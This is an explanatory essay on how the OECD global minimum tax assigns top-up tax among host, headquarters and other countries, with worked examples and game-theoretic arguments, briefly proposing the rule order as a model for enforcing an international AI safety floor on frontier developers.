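# The rule order of the global minimum tax as a model for enforcing an AI safety floor

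## What problem was the global minimum tax meant to solve?

The global minimum tax is an international arrangement under which large multinational companies should pay at least 15% tax on their profit in every country where they operate, after a fixed allowance for their staff and physical assets there. It covers groups with yearly revenue of €750 million or more. Governments negotiated it between 2019 and 2021 in the Inclusive Framework, a forum of about 140 countries and territories run by the G20 and the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich states). Official documents call it Pillar Two or the GloBE (Global Anti-Base Erosion) rules. A country may still tax profit at 5%, or not at all, but other countries may then collect the difference up to 15%, in a fixed order.

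### How a multinational group pays tax

A multinational is usually a parent company that owns subsidiaries, each a separate legal person that normally pays tax where it is resident. The headquarters country is where the parent is located, and a host country is one where the group has a subsidiary and declares profit, even if little work is done there. If a German parent owns a factory company in Poland and a patent-holding company on an island with no corporation tax, Germany is the headquarters country, and Poland and the island are host countries. By long convention, the host country taxes the profit first. The headquarters country then either exempts that profit when it is paid to the parent as a dividend, or taxes it but gives credit for the tax already paid.

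Companies in a group trade with one another, so the group has some control over where its profit appears. The Polish company can pay the island company to use a patent, which lowers profit in Poland and raises it on the island without moving the factory. Each dollar of profit shifted from a country with a 20% tax rate to one with a zero rate saves the group 20 cents. Tax law requires the two companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would, but there may be no comparable price for a unique patent. The OECD (2019) reported that several governments considered the problem worst for intangible property, such as patents, and for loans inside a group.

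Studies using different kinds of data estimate that multinationals shift large amounts of profit. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, found that foreign-owned companies were about ten times as profitable as local ones in a number of low-tax countries. From that gap they estimated that multinationals shift 36% of their profits to tax havens. Some of the gap could mean that multinationals are better businesses, though a tenfold difference is hard to explain that way. Garcia-Bernardo and Jansky (2023) used groups' country-by-country reports of their profits, and put the amount shifted in 2017 at over $850 billion. Earlier reforms seem to have done little to reduce profit shifting. Wier and Zucman, in *Global Profit Shifting, 1975–2019*, found that havens' share of multinational profit held at about 37% from 2015 to 2019, even though governments were already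 carrying out a major programme against the practice. The share of the world's corporate tax revenue lost to profit shifting rose from 9% to 10%.

### Paper profit and real factories

A low tax rate can also attract factories and the jobs in them, so governments that fear losing factories have a reason to cut their own rates. The average headline rate of corporation tax fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.5% in 2019, according to the OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics 2026* (2026).

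That fall is better evidence of competition for paper profit than of competition for factories. The Oxford economist Michael Devereux explains why in a 2022 working paper, *International Tax Competition and Coordination with a Global Minimum Tax*. A group that moves profit on paper looks at the headline rate, because each dollar it moves escapes that rate. A group choosing where to build a plant looks at the tax bill as a share of the plant's total expected earnings, which a government can lower through generous deductions without cutting the headline rate. Devereux contrasts both cases with value added tax, which a country charges where the customer is. Sellers cannot easily move their customers, so governments feel little pressure to match a neighbour's lower VAT rate.

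The average headline rate has stayed near 21.2% since 2020. It began to level off before the minimum tax legislation was drafted, so the timing alone gives no reason to credit the tax.

Members of the Inclusive Framework disagreed about which kind of tax competition they wanted to stop. *The Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Tax Competition* (Devereux and Vella, 2023) traces the dispute through the negotiating papers. Some governments wanted to address only profit shifting. This was consistent with the OECD's 2013 action plan against tax avoidance, which stated that "no or low taxation is not per se a cause of concern" and objected only to practices that separate taxable profit from the work that earns it. On this view, a country does nothing wrong by charging no tax on a real factory. Other governments objected to very low taxation even where the factory was real. Their argument, set out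 in the OECD's 2019 work programme, was that a race to the bottom shifts the cost of public services onto wages and consumption, because workers and shoppers cannot leave as easily as capital can. Developing countries could also lose by granting tax breaks to investors who might have come anyway.

The dispute came down to how much profit from real activity the minimum tax should exempt. A generous exemption would spare a factory but not an island company that holds patents, while a tax with no exemption would reach both. The compromise exempts an amount equal to 5% of payroll and 5% of the value of tangible assets in the country, with higher percentages during a ten-year transition. The minimum tax applies only to the remaining profit, called excess profit. Devereux cites an estimate from European data that the exemption would shelter an average of about 21% of profit in a country. Devereux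 and Vella call the percentage arbitrary and conclude that governments never clearly chose between the two aims. The tax reaches further than the first group of governments wanted, but still leaves countries some room to compete for factories.

The term "tax competition" was ambiguous. A floor, meaning a minimum that applies wherever a company is based, can apply to the total tax a company pays or to the tax that host countries collect. Devereux and Vella show the difference with an example in which company X is resident in country A and can earn $100 in either country B or country C. B and C both tax profit at 15%, and A also taxes X's worldwide profit at 15%.

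- If A gives no credit for foreign tax, X pays $30 wherever it invests. C can then attract the investment by cutting its rate to 10%, which saves X $5. X is certain to pay a minimum, yet B and C still have every reason to undercut each other.
- If A gives full credit, X pays $15 in total. When C cuts its rate to 10%, A collects the missing $5 and X is no better off. C has given up revenue and attracted nobody.

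In 2019 the OECD still wrote of stopping a "harmful race to the bottom". Devereux and Vella found that the phrase then disappeared from the official texts, where the stated aim from 2020 was only that multinationals pay a minimum tax somewhere. They attribute the change to political sensitivities. The weaker aim suits large, rich countries, which mainly worry about losing profits and plants to other countries. A small country that relies on attracting investment needs the race itself to stop. Without a minimum on what host countries collect, it may end up with a zero rate and no revenue, yet no advantage over neighbours that have also cut their rates to zero.

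### Why no country wanted to go first

Tax competition resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two similar countries each tax $1 billion of company profit at 20% and raise $200 million. If one cuts its rate to 15% and attracts half of the other's profit, it raises $225 million and the other raises only $100 million. The second country does better to match the cut, which brings the profit back and raises its revenue to $150 million. Each country then has the profit it started with and $50 million less revenue.

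Devereux applies the comparison to a small number of large countries, and it fits tax havens less well. A haven with few factories loses little revenue by charging a zero rate, and it gains from whatever profit arrives, at least until other havens copy it. If the large countries agreed to raise their rates together, they could largely end the competition for factories among themselves, because a factory needs infrastructure that an island haven cannot readily supply. Shifting profit on paper requires hardly any infrastructure, so havens could still attract it. Devereux argues that even if all 140 members of the Inclusive Framework charged the same rate, groups could go on shifting profit to some country outside it. A minimum tax therefore has to reach a group's worldwide profit, wherever the group declares it, and the obvious country to collect it is the one where the parent company is based.

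But parent companies can move too, a problem the United States faced after Congress enacted a minimum tax on the foreign profit of US groups in 2017, known as GILTI (global intangible low-taxed income). The law taxed half of a group's foreign profit above a 10% return on its tangible assets abroad, and gave a credit for 80% of the foreign tax it had paid. At the US rate of 21%, such profit was taxed at 10.5% if it had borne no foreign tax. A competitor whose parent was in a country without such a tax owed nothing comparable. This gave US groups a new reason to "invert", or move the parent company to another country, and gave founders a reason to start new companies outside the United States. Congress tightened its rules against inversion, but those could apply only to companies that were already American.

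The effect of the 2017 law's minimum tax is hard to isolate because the law also cut the US corporate rate to 21% and created a further tax relief, both of which made it less attractive for companies to leave. Still, no other country followed with a similar tax, and Devereux infers that other governments judged the risk too great. The United States was probably the country best placed to act alone, because it is a large market and has the legal means to make departure difficult.

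In 2021 the Biden administration proposed to go further, raising the domestic rate to 28% and the minimum on foreign profit to 21%, calculated separately for each country. Both steps would have widened the difference in tax between US groups and their foreign rivals, so the administration tried to persuade other governments to adopt minimum taxes too. France and Germany already favoured a worldwide minimum to combat profit shifting, and the American push sped up the talks and made them more serious.

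Agreeing on a minimum tax does not by itself remove the temptation to undercut it. Devereux compares the tax to a cartel of businesses that fix a price. Once the others hold to the price, any member can gain by undercutting them, unless they can threaten a response that would not hurt them to carry out. The negotiators wrote such a threat into the rules as a backstop, a power that one state uses only when the state with the first claim has not acted.

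### From proposal to law, 2019 to 2022

The Inclusive Framework approved a first policy note in January 2019, asked for public comment the next month, and received more than 200 submissions totaling over 2,000 pages. At the end of May its members agreed on the OECD's *Programme of Work to Develop a Consensus Solution to the Tax Challenges* (2019), which split the work into two pillars. Pillar One would give countries where customers live a share of the right to tax the very largest companies. Pillar Two was the minimum tax. The OECD's *Global Anti-Base Erosion Proposal (“GloBE”)* (2019), which staff published for consultation in November, did not yet set a rate but already contained the plan's main parts: a charge on the parent company, a second charge for other countries to use, and an ordering rule so that two states would not tax the same profit twice.

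The OECD's *Statement on a Two-Pillar Solution to Address the Tax Challenges* (2021) set the rate at 15%, and 136 members joined it on 8 October 2021. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan and Sri Lanka stayed out, according to the tax news service RegFollower (2021). By 4 November, 137 members had agreed, according to a later copy of the OECD text.

The statement is eight pages long and is not a treaty. The British government called it a "political agreement" in HM Treasury's *Statement on transition to new Pillar 1 international tax rules*. For Pillar One, the members planned a binding multilateral convention that each state would have to ratify. The core of Pillar Two did not need a convention, because each country could write the rules into its own tax law. The members gave those rules the status of a "common approach", which means that no member has to adopt them, but any member that does must apply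 them in the agreed way. Every member, whether or not it adopts the rules, also accepts that other members may apply them in the agreed order.

The last of these commitments is the unusual one, because even a government that did not want to take part in the tax agreed to let others collect it from companies on its territory. The commitment was political, and no treaty made it binding. The United States, which had done so much to bring about the agreement, later obtained an exemption for its own multinational groups.

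In December 2021 the OECD published the Model Rules, a template for national legislation. The rules gave the host country a right that the October statement had not mentioned, to collect the missing tax itself before any other country could. Devereux calls this a major concession to low-tax countries and says it is unclear what governments thought they were agreeing to in October. The timetable, which called for laws in 2022 and the tax in effect from 2023, proved too optimistic. EU tax measures need the consent of every member state, and this came so slowly that in September 2022 France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain announced that they would go ahead without it if necessary. On 15 December 2022 the Council of the EU adopted a directive, which legally required member states to adopt rules that had until then been optional.

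### The parallel question for AI

AI safety rules raise a similar question. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, and its home state is where it has its headquarters and trains those models. Only a few states, chiefly the United States and China, are home to any frontier developers. Far more are deployment-market states, where people buy or use AI from a developer based elsewhere. A home state may keep its safety duties light so that its companies can move faster or spend less than their rivals, while people in other states bear part of the risk. A safety floor would be a minimum set of safety measures that applies to a developer wherever it is based. Could deployment-market states enforce such a floor on developers whose home state does not, and would a fixed order of claims, like the minimum tax's, help them do it?

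## Which country collects the missing tax, and in what order?

Countries can take turns collecting a missing tax only if they agree on how much is missing. The OECD's Model Rules of December 2021, formally *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy*, therefore first set out how to calculate the top-up tax, the amount needed to raise a group's tax to the minimum in each country where it operates. They then specify which of the group's companies must pay it, and so which government receives it.

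*Strategic Incentives for Adopting the Global Minimum Tax* (Cui, 2024) explains the rules with an imaginary corporate group. The parent company is in country U. The group has subsidiaries in countries X and Y, where it pays more than 15% tax, and another in country Z, where it pays less. Suppose the subsidiary in Z earns €100 million in a year and pays €5 million in tax there.

### How much tax is missing

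The rules cover a group if its revenue reached €750 million in at least two of the previous four years and it has at least one subsidiary or branch outside the parent's country. Government bodies, non-profit organisations and pension funds are exempt. International Tax Review's *Top 20 questions and answers on new GloBE Model Rules Commentary* explains why a common threshold also protects the order of claims. If one country applied the last rule in the order to groups with revenue of €500 million or more, that rule could become the main one for groups between €500 million and €750 million, although it is meant as a backstop.

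The calculation begins with the effective tax rate, which is the tax the group pays in a country divided by its profit there. The profit figure comes from the numbers the group already prepares for its consolidated accounts, with some adjustments, such as removing most dividends from other companies and adding back bribes and large fines. It does not use Z's own definition of taxable profit. Whether Z taxes the whole €100 million at 5% or exempts half of it and taxes the rest at 10%, the subsidiary pays €5 million on accounting profit of €100 million, so its effective rate is 5%. Only taxes on income count towards the rate, so VAT, payroll taxes and property taxes do not raise it.

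The group has one effective tax rate in Z, averaged across all its companies there. A second company in Z paying 25% would raise that rate and shrink the shortfall. Tax paid in X or Y doesn't affect the rate in Z, because the rules never average across countries.

The next step is to calculate the allowance, which is 5% of payroll plus 5% of tangible assets. If the subsidiary in Z spends €100 million on staff and owns buildings and machines worth €300 million, its allowance is €5 million plus €15 million, or €20 million. The 5% rates are permanent from 2033. Devereux and Vella describe the transition, which started in 2023 at 10% of payroll and 8% of assets, with both rates falling every year until then. At the 2026 rates of 9.4% and 7.4%, the same payroll and assets would give an allowance of €31.6 million.

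With the permanent percentages, the top-up tax for Z, in millions of euros, works out as follows:

- top-up percentage = 15% − 5% = 10%
- excess profit = 100 − 20 = 80
- top-up tax = 10% × 80 = 8

The full formula also adds corrections for earlier years and subtracts any top-up that Z itself has charged. A group can treat the top-up as zero in a country where its average revenue is below €10 million and its average profit is below €1 million.

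The allowance reduces the profit subject to the top-up, but it is not used to calculate the effective tax rate. Devereux and Vella report that nobody outside the negotiations could be sure of this until the Model Rules came out. If the allowance were also subtracted when calculating the rate, the effective rate in Z would be 5 divided by 80, or 6.25%, and the top-up would be €7 million.

The €8 million and the €5 million already paid total €13 million, or 13% of the subsidiary's profit. This is below 15% because the 15% floor applies only to excess profit. A group that paid no ordinary tax in Z would owe a top-up of 15% of €80 million, or €12 million, which is the least it could pay under the formula.

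### Three taxes that can collect it

Each country in the example has a tax it can use to collect the €8 million. Z, the host country, can charge the subsidiary a qualified domestic minimum top-up tax (QDMTT). U can charge the parent company under the income inclusion rule (IIR). X and Y can charge the group's companies in their territory under the undertaxed profits rule (UTPR). Cui adds a country H, home to a holding company through which the parent owns the subsidiary in Z. H can apply an IIR if U does not.

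The table shows how much each government receives, in millions of euros, depending on which of them have adopted a rule.

| Rules in force | Z | U | H | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z has a QDMTT, whatever the others have | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z has no QDMTT, U has an IIR | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither Z nor U has a rule, H has an IIR | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Only X and Y have a rule, the UTPR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
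| Only X has a rule, the UTPR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| No country has a rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The host country

The QDMTT, which has no chapter of its own in the Model Rules, takes priority because the formula for the top-up tax subtracts it. If Z charges €8 million, the formula gives 10% × €80 million − €8 million, which is zero. U, X and Y then have nothing left to collect, whatever their own laws provide.

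Before the Model Rules added this subtraction, U would have had the first claim to the €8 million. Within weeks, Devereux, Vella and Wardell-Burrus (2022) wrote in *Pillar 2* that the addition "effectively alters the rule order" and therefore how the revenue is divided among countries. The OECD's *Pillar Two Model Rules in a Nutshell* describes the credit for the domestic tax as a way to preserve each country's primary right to tax its own income.

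Z could always have stopped U from collecting the top-up by raising its ordinary corporation tax, but that would have been clumsier. The top-up disappears only when ordinary tax reaches 15% of the whole profit, so Z would have had to collect €15 million from the subsidiary. With a QDMTT, Z collects €13 million in all and still leaves nothing for U. Z can also limit the QDMTT to groups large enough to fall under the rules and leave smaller companies at the old rate.

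### The parent company's country

If Z has no QDMTT, U's IIR makes the parent company pay U €8 million on profit the subsidiary earned in Z, even if the subsidiary has never paid a dividend. Many countries already tax parent companies on some of the undistributed profit of their foreign subsidiaries and give credit for tax paid abroad. Cui describes the IIR as a tax of this kind, set at 15%.

If U has no IIR, the duty moves down the ownership chain to the holding company in H. H loses its claim once U requires the parent to apply an IIR that the other countries recognise. In a longer chain, the highest company whose country has an IIR generally pays.

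Outside shareholders can change this top-down order. Suppose investors outside the group own 30% of the holding company in H, which owns all of the subsidiary in Z. The parent's share of the subsidiary's profit is then 70%, so U alone could charge only €5.6 million. To prevent the rest from being lost, the OECD rules let H charge first whenever outsiders own more than 20% of such a company. H collects the full €8 million, and U reduces its own claim to zero because H has already charged the tax.

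If outside investors instead own 10% of the subsidiary in Z directly, the IIR reaches only the parent's 90% share, so U collects €7.2 million. The other €0.8 million goes uncollected, because X and Y must treat the top-up as zero once the parent's whole stake is subject to a recognised IIR. A QDMTT in Z would collect the full €8 million. Which rule applies first can therefore affect how much tax is collected as well as which country collects it.

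### The other countries where the group operates

The UTPR applies to any top-up tax left over after the IIR. If an IIR covers the parent's entire stake in the subsidiary, X and Y have no claim. If it covers only part of the stake, they can claim only the tax that the IIR did not collect. For example, if the parent owned 60% of the subsidiary through H and 40% directly, and H had an IIR but U did not, H would collect €4.8 million and €3.2 million would remain for the UTPR.

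When neither Z, U nor H has acted, the whole €8 million is available, and X and Y need a way to divide it. Each country's share depends half on employees and half on tangible assets:

share of X = 50% × (employees in X ÷ employees in all UTPR countries) + 50% × (tangible assets in X ÷ tangible assets in all UTPR countries)

Suppose the group has 750 employees in X and 250 in Y, and tangible assets worth €200 million in each. X has 75% of the employees and 50% of the assets, so its share is 37.5% + 25%, or 62.5%. It collects €5 million, and Y collects the other €3 million.

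The formula counts only countries that have a recognised UTPR in force. If Y repealed its rule, its employees and buildings would drop out of both fractions, X's share would rise to 100%, and X would collect the full €8 million. The group's total bill would stay the same. Likewise, a country that introduces a UTPR takes its share from the other UTPR countries without adding to the group's bill, unless it is the first to have one.

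The amount a country can collect under the formula depends on the group's staff and tangible assets there, not on its sales. A country where the group has millions of customers but no company or branch receives nothing, because a country can use the UTPR to charge only group companies located there.

Under the Model Rules, the UTPR works by refusing deductions. X disallows enough of the local subsidiary's expenses to raise its ordinary tax by the amount X is due to collect. If X's corporation tax rate is 25%, it disallows €20 million of expenses to collect its €5 million. A country may instead make an equivalent adjustment under its own law. The subsidiary in X need not own any part of the subsidiary in Z or have done business with it. Lawyers disagree about whether the UTPR amounts to a new power to tax profit outside a country's borders, and Cui argues that it raises serious questions of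 international law on either reading.

Refusing a deduction raises no tax if the subsidiary in X is making a large enough loss. X then carries the uncollected amount forward to later years. Until X has collected all of it, X's share of new top-up tax is normally zero, its employees and assets do not count in the formula, and the new tax is allocated to Y. If every UTPR country has an uncollected amount, this restriction does not apply, so the new top-up tax can still be allocated.

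### How one country's rule switches off another's

A country gives way only to a rule with qualified status, meaning that the other countries recognise it as good enough to apply in place of their own. Without this test, Z could stop U from collecting the tax by passing a QDMTT that Z never enforced.

The Model Rules set similar conditions for all three taxes. The national law must be equivalent to the common rules, and the government must administer it so that it produces the results they intend. The government must also not provide benefits related to the tax. If Z charged the subsidiary €8 million and paid the same sum back through a grant tied to the tax, the group would be no worse off than before. Z's tax would fail the test, and U would no longer have to subtract the €8 million from its own claim. (Refundable tax credits fall under separate and more generous rules.)

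If U had an IIR that did not qualify, the group could also be charged twice, because the ordering rules would not stop X and Y from charging the €8 million that U had already charged. Groups therefore have their own reason to want their governments' rules recognised. The parent's legal duty to apply a recognised IIR switches off the UTPR, so X and Y do not first have to check that U's tax office has received the money.

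Members of the Inclusive Framework decide on qualified status through peer review. A law can count as qualified before its full review by passing a simpler transitional procedure. In January 2025, the OECD first published a central record of the laws that had passed this procedure, according to OECD Pillars' *QDMTT Safe Harbour*. RegFollower reported that by May 2026 the OECD had added the domestic top-up taxes of the Bahamas, Kenya, Kuwait and Oman. Kenya had declined to join the October 2021 statement, but other countries now treat its tax as coming before theirs.

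Z's calculation can differ from U's even if Z's QDMTT has qualified status, for example because Z uses local accounting standards. If Z arrived at €7.5 million where the common calculation gave €8 million, U could collect the remaining €0.5 million. To spare groups a second calculation, the members created a QDMTT safe harbour, under which other countries treat the top-up for Z as zero. Its conditions are stricter than those for ordinary qualified status. One of them, the consistency standard, requires Z's law to include all the adjustments in the common rules.

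Countries also have to update their laws as the common interpretation grows. The current commentary, the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), includes guidance issued between March 2022 and January 2026. A government that copied the original text into national law may need to amend that law or provide for later guidance to apply. National law still determines what a company owes. OECD Pillars, a specialist tax site, notes that some countries have clauses requiring courts and officials to follow the common interpretation, but that their effect varies between legal systems.

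Countries also need information to apply the order of claims. X cannot work out its share without knowing the group's profit and tax in Z, whether Z or U has a prior claim, and how many people the group employs in Y. Groups supply this data in a standard annual return, which tax authorities exchange under agreements between them. In April, as the first deadline approached, the OECD (2026) announced that tax authorities were preparing for delays in opening filing portals and activating these exchanges.

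### Low-taxed profit in the parent's own country

U, like Z, can undertax profit. Suppose the parent company earns €200 million in U. U's headline rate may be well above 15%, but tax breaks for research and investment reduce the parent's bill to €22 million, or 11%. With an allowance of €50 million, the excess profit is €150 million. The top-up percentage is 4%, so the top-up tax is €6 million.

U's IIR does not ordinarily reach this profit. The IIR grew out of rules about foreign subsidiaries, and the Model Rules limit it to low-taxed companies outside the country that applies it. A country can write a broader law, as the EU did in its 2022 directive, which also covers large groups that operate only within one member state. H's IIR cannot reach the profit either, because the holding company in H is below the parent in the chain and owns no part of the parent.

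Only two of the taxes can then collect the €6 million. U can charge it through its own QDMTT. If U does not, X and Y can collect it under the UTPR. With the same employee numbers and assets as before, X would receive €3.75 million and Y €2.25 million.

This claim stands even though U has an IIR and applies it to the subsidiary in Z. An IIR blocks the UTPR only for the companies it applies to, and the parent is not one of them. A headquarters country that wants to keep foreign governments from taxing its companies' domestic profit therefore needs a QDMTT, or enough ordinary tax to bring the effective rate to 15%. If U had no IIR and neither U nor Z had a QDMTT, X and Y could divide the top-up tax on profit in U and Z, €14 million in all.

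The order has one large exception. EY (2026) reports that a January 2026 agreement lets groups with a parent in the United States opt out of the IIR and the UTPR from 2026, though they remain subject to QDMTTs. If U were the United States and the group opted out, Z could still collect its €8 million, but X and Y could collect nothing on the profit in either Z or U.

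## Why would a country adopt the floor without being forced to?

The order of claims decides which country may collect the €8 million, but outside the EU no country has to enact any of the three taxes. Supporters of the design argue that governments will enact them anyway, because once enough countries have the taxes, each remaining country is better off enacting them too. Such an arrangement is self-enforcing, meaning that each state has its own reason to join and keep it without a central enforcer.

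Tax lawyers noticed early how ingenious this design was. Around a congress in Berlin in 2022, one speaker called it "diabolical engineering", and Pascal Saint-Amans, the OECD's outgoing head of tax, spoke of its "devilish logic". Both meant it as praise, according to Mason (2022) in *A Wrench in GLOBE’s Diabolical Machinery*. Devereux, an economist, makes much the same argument. He asks whether the agreement is "incentive compatible", meaning that following it is in each country's own interest.

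### What the host country gains

In the running example, country Z collects €5 million from a subsidiary that earns €100 million, and the top-up tax is €8 million. Z keeps its rate low to attract companies like this one. Suppose Z expects another country to collect the €8 million if Z does not. The group will then pay €13 million on its profit in Z either way. Z receives all €13 million if it adopts a domestic top-up tax (QDMTT). Otherwise it receives €5 million, and its low rate no longer saves the group anything.

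The extra administration should also cost little. *The Case for Domestic Minimum Taxes on Multinationals* (Noked, 2022) points out that large groups have to do most of the calculation anyway to comply with other countries' rules. Switzerland, a traditional low-tax country, proposed amending its constitution so that it could charge the tax, reasoning that if it could not protect multinationals from the minimum, it might as well collect the money itself.

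An island that hosts little more than patent-holding companies has less to gain from adopting a QDMTT. A group that put its profit there only to avoid tax has little reason to stay once the island charges 15%. Other countries may also claim the same profit under their ordinary anti-avoidance laws, even if the island has a QDMTT. Noked suggested treating adoption as a natural experiment, in which the offshore centres that decline are probably those with little real activity.

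A host can have good reason to adopt the QDMTT and still be worse off than before the floor existed. Kuźniacki and Visser (2024), who advise on tax at the accounting firm PwC, cite a study by Malaysia's central bank of six multinationals that invested in the country's electronics industry between 2013 and 2015. Tax breaks cut the companies' average effective rate to 7.4% and cost the government 600 million ringgit a year. The companies employed about 48,000 Malaysians and paid them 3.3 billion ringgit a year in wages. These totals do not show how many of the jobs would have come without the tax breaks. But if the tax breaks did bring the jobs, the floor deprives Malaysia of a useful policy, and the QDMTT only lets it keep the tax that other countries would otherwise take.

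### What the headquarters country gains

Z's reasoning depends on another country being ready to collect the tax if Z doesn't. The first candidate is country U, where the parent company is based, which would collect it under the income inclusion rule (IIR). An IIR alone may not last, because parent companies can move to a country without one. Devereux considers it at least conceivable that they would gather in small havens outside the agreement.

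The undertaxed profits rule (UTPR) is meant to make such a move pointless. If U refuses to apply an IIR, X and Y collect the €8 million from the group's companies on their territory. The group pays as much as before, and U receives nothing. A parent that left U for another country without an IIR would face the same charge. U therefore cannot attract parent companies by refusing, so it may as well collect the tax itself.

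Mason uses the term "fiscal fail-safe" for a rule of this kind, under which one country automatically taxes if another does not. Governments had already tried the idea on hybrid instruments, which one country treats as debt and another as shares. A company could deduct its payments as interest in the first country while the recipient paid no tax on them in the second. Governments agreed that the payer's country should refuse the deduction and that, if it didn't, the recipient's country should tax the payment. Action by either country was enough, which mattered because some countries deliberately helped companies exploit the mismatch and were unlikely to cooperate.

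How much the UTPR adds depends partly on how easily parent companies move. Cui doubts they move much. Most of the evidence comes from American inversions, which usually relocate a holding company and leave the working headquarters in place. Holding companies between the parent and its subsidiaries do move easily, which makes country H an unreliable substitute for U. If H applied an IIR, groups could shift their holding companies to a country without one.

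### How many countries are enough

Devereux argues that the agreement needed 140 members only to be politically acceptable. OECD members, or even the G7 alone, would probably have achieved a similar result. Once these large headquarters countries apply the IIR and the UTPR, host countries elsewhere have a reason to collect the top-up tax themselves.

Whether a few countries are a "critical mass" depends on where multinationals have subsidiaries, since a country can charge the UTPR only to groups with companies there. The economist Martin Simmler tested this in 2022 with 11,334 company accounts for 2018, all from groups with revenue above €750 million. Their combined profit was about €5 trillion. The table gives some of his results, as Devereux reports them. Each figure is a share of the total profit of groups whose parent is in the country on the left.

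| Parent's country | Groups with no subsidiary in another G7 country | Groups with a US subsidiary | Groups with a UK subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | – | 86% |
| Canada | 1% | 98% | 46% |
| Japan | 5% | 94% | 80% |
| Germany | 4% | 89% | 90% |
| France | 1% | 93% | 94% |
| United Kingdom | 3% | 94% | – |
| Italy | 11% | 76% | 82% |

US-parented groups with no subsidiary in another G7 country earn only 4% of the profit of all US-parented groups. If the other six countries had a UTPR, hardly any large American group would be out of their reach. Sometimes one country's UTPR would be enough. UK-parented groups with a US subsidiary earn 94% of the profit of all UK-parented groups, so Simmler estimates that if Britain refused the IIR and the United States had a UTPR, the United States could tax 94% of the base Britain gave up.

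That estimate is probably too high, because Simmler recorded whether a group had a subsidiary in a country, not how much it earned there. Cui points out that a group would leave a country rather than pay more tax there than it earns there, so its profit in that country limits what the country can collect. Britain, for example, could not collect the top-up on a whole American group that had only a small sales office in London. The percentages also cover all of a group's profit, including profit already taxed above 15%. Simmler had ownership data for only about half of the accounts, although Devereux reports no sign that this biased the results. The figures are good evidence that the G7 countries can reach almost every large group based in one of them, but much weaker evidence of how much tax those countries could collect.

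### The cost of letting hosts collect first

In 2024 Cui challenged the part of the argument that seems strongest, the host's right to collect first. He measures a country's interest by its national income, which includes its residents' earnings as well as its government's revenue. If residents of U own the whole group, a tax by U moves money from U's shareholders to U's treasury and leaves U as a whole no poorer, while a tax by Z takes the money out of U.

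The table applies this to the €8 million, assuming for now that no country has a UTPR and that the subsidiary stays in Z. The figures are changes from a world without the floor, in millions of euros.

| Rules in force | Z's revenue | U's revenue | U's national income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| U has an IIR | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| U has an IIR and Z has a QDMTT | +8 | 0 | −8 |
| Z has a QDMTT | +8 | 0 | −8 |

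When U introduces an IIR, Z has a strong incentive to respond with a QDMTT. U's revenue then falls back to zero, and its shareholders are still €8 million poorer. A government in U that foresaw this would not introduce the IIR.

Now suppose both rules are in force and U repeals its IIR. U gives up no revenue, because the IIR was collecting nothing. The group can then escape the top-up by moving its business to a host without a QDMTT. If Z repeals its own tax to stop the group from leaving, the floor is gone and U's shareholders get their €8 million back. Cui concludes that the two rules cannot stably coexist, because the IIR gives Z its reason to adopt the QDMTT, which then gives U a reason to drop the IIR.

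Whether Z repeals its QDMTT depends on how easily the subsidiary could leave. Z would collect a certain €5 million if it repealed the tax, or €13 million if it kept the tax and the subsidiary stayed. On revenue alone, it should keep the QDMTT unless the chance of departure is above about 62% (8 divided by 13). But Z would also lose the subsidiary's €100 million payroll if it left, so a much smaller chance of departure could justify repeal. A company that only holds patents can leave quickly but would take few jobs with it, whereas a factory would take many but is slow to move.

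Z could avoid some of this risk by charging the QDMTT only where another country would otherwise collect. Cui calls this a targeted QDMTT, and Barbados adopted something close to it. According to Kuźniacki and Visser, until the end of 2024 Barbados's tax applied only if the parent's country had an IIR or the group's companies in Barbados faced an IIR or a UTPR elsewhere. Barbados evidently saw the tax as a response to other countries' rules.

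Cui bases the size of the loss on estimates for Germany by Fuest and Neumeier (2022), in *The Revenue Effect of a Global Effective Minimum Tax*. Cui reports their estimate that a German IIR could collect €5.1 to 6.7 billion a year directly from the existing low-taxed profit of German groups if host countries did nothing. If host countries collected the tax first, Germany would gain only €1.7 to 1.9 billion, all of it because groups would shift less profit out of Germany. For all non-American groups in the data, the direct revenue would be €40 to 49 billion and the gain from reduced shifting €21 to 23 billion.

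The pattern also appears in the ifo Institute's *Germany to Earn EUR 1.6–6.2 Billion in Additional Tax Revenue* (2022), which put Germany's gain at up to €6.2 billion if low-tax countries did not react and €1.6 billion if they collected the tax themselves. Cui treats the whole €5.1 to 6.7 billion as German income lost to foreign governments. This probably overstates the loss somewhat, because the estimate assumes that profit stays where it is, and any profit that groups bring back to Germany is no longer subject to a top-up tax abroad.

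### Whether the UTPR prevents the floor from unravelling

The next table includes X and Y, which have done nothing so far, and shows the change in U's national income on Cui's accounting, again in millions of euros. It assumes that the group's business stays where it is.

| What Z does | No UTPR, U has no IIR | No UTPR, U has an IIR | X and Y have a UTPR, U has no IIR | X and Y have a UTPR, U has an IIR |
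|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z never adopts a QDMTT | 0 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Z adopts one only if U has an IIR | 0 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Z has one in any case | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

If no country has a UTPR, adopting the IIR can cost U €8 million and never makes it better off. If X and Y have a UTPR, the IIR costs U nothing, and it saves U €8 million if Z stays passive. Cui expects Z to react, as in the second row. U then loses €8 million to X and Y or to Z, whether or not it has an IIR. He concludes that the UTPR cannot make U adopt an IIR.

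Cui is right that U has only a weak reason to keep the IIR, because if U is otherwise indifferent, a small administrative cost could be enough to make it repeal the rule. But U also no longer has a reason to bring the floor down. In Cui's account of how the floor unravels, U recovers €8 million by repealing the IIR and waiting for Z to drop its QDMTT. If X and Y are ready to collect the tax, U recovers nothing and the group still pays the minimum. The floor can therefore survive without U's IIR as long as X and Y keep their rule and can collect the money.

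Cui agrees that the UTPR works for profit earned in U itself. If U leaves the €6 million top-up on that profit to X and Y, they collect it from a group that U's residents own. So a headquarters country has a strong reason to raise its own companies' domestic tax to the minimum, even if its reason for adopting an IIR is weak.

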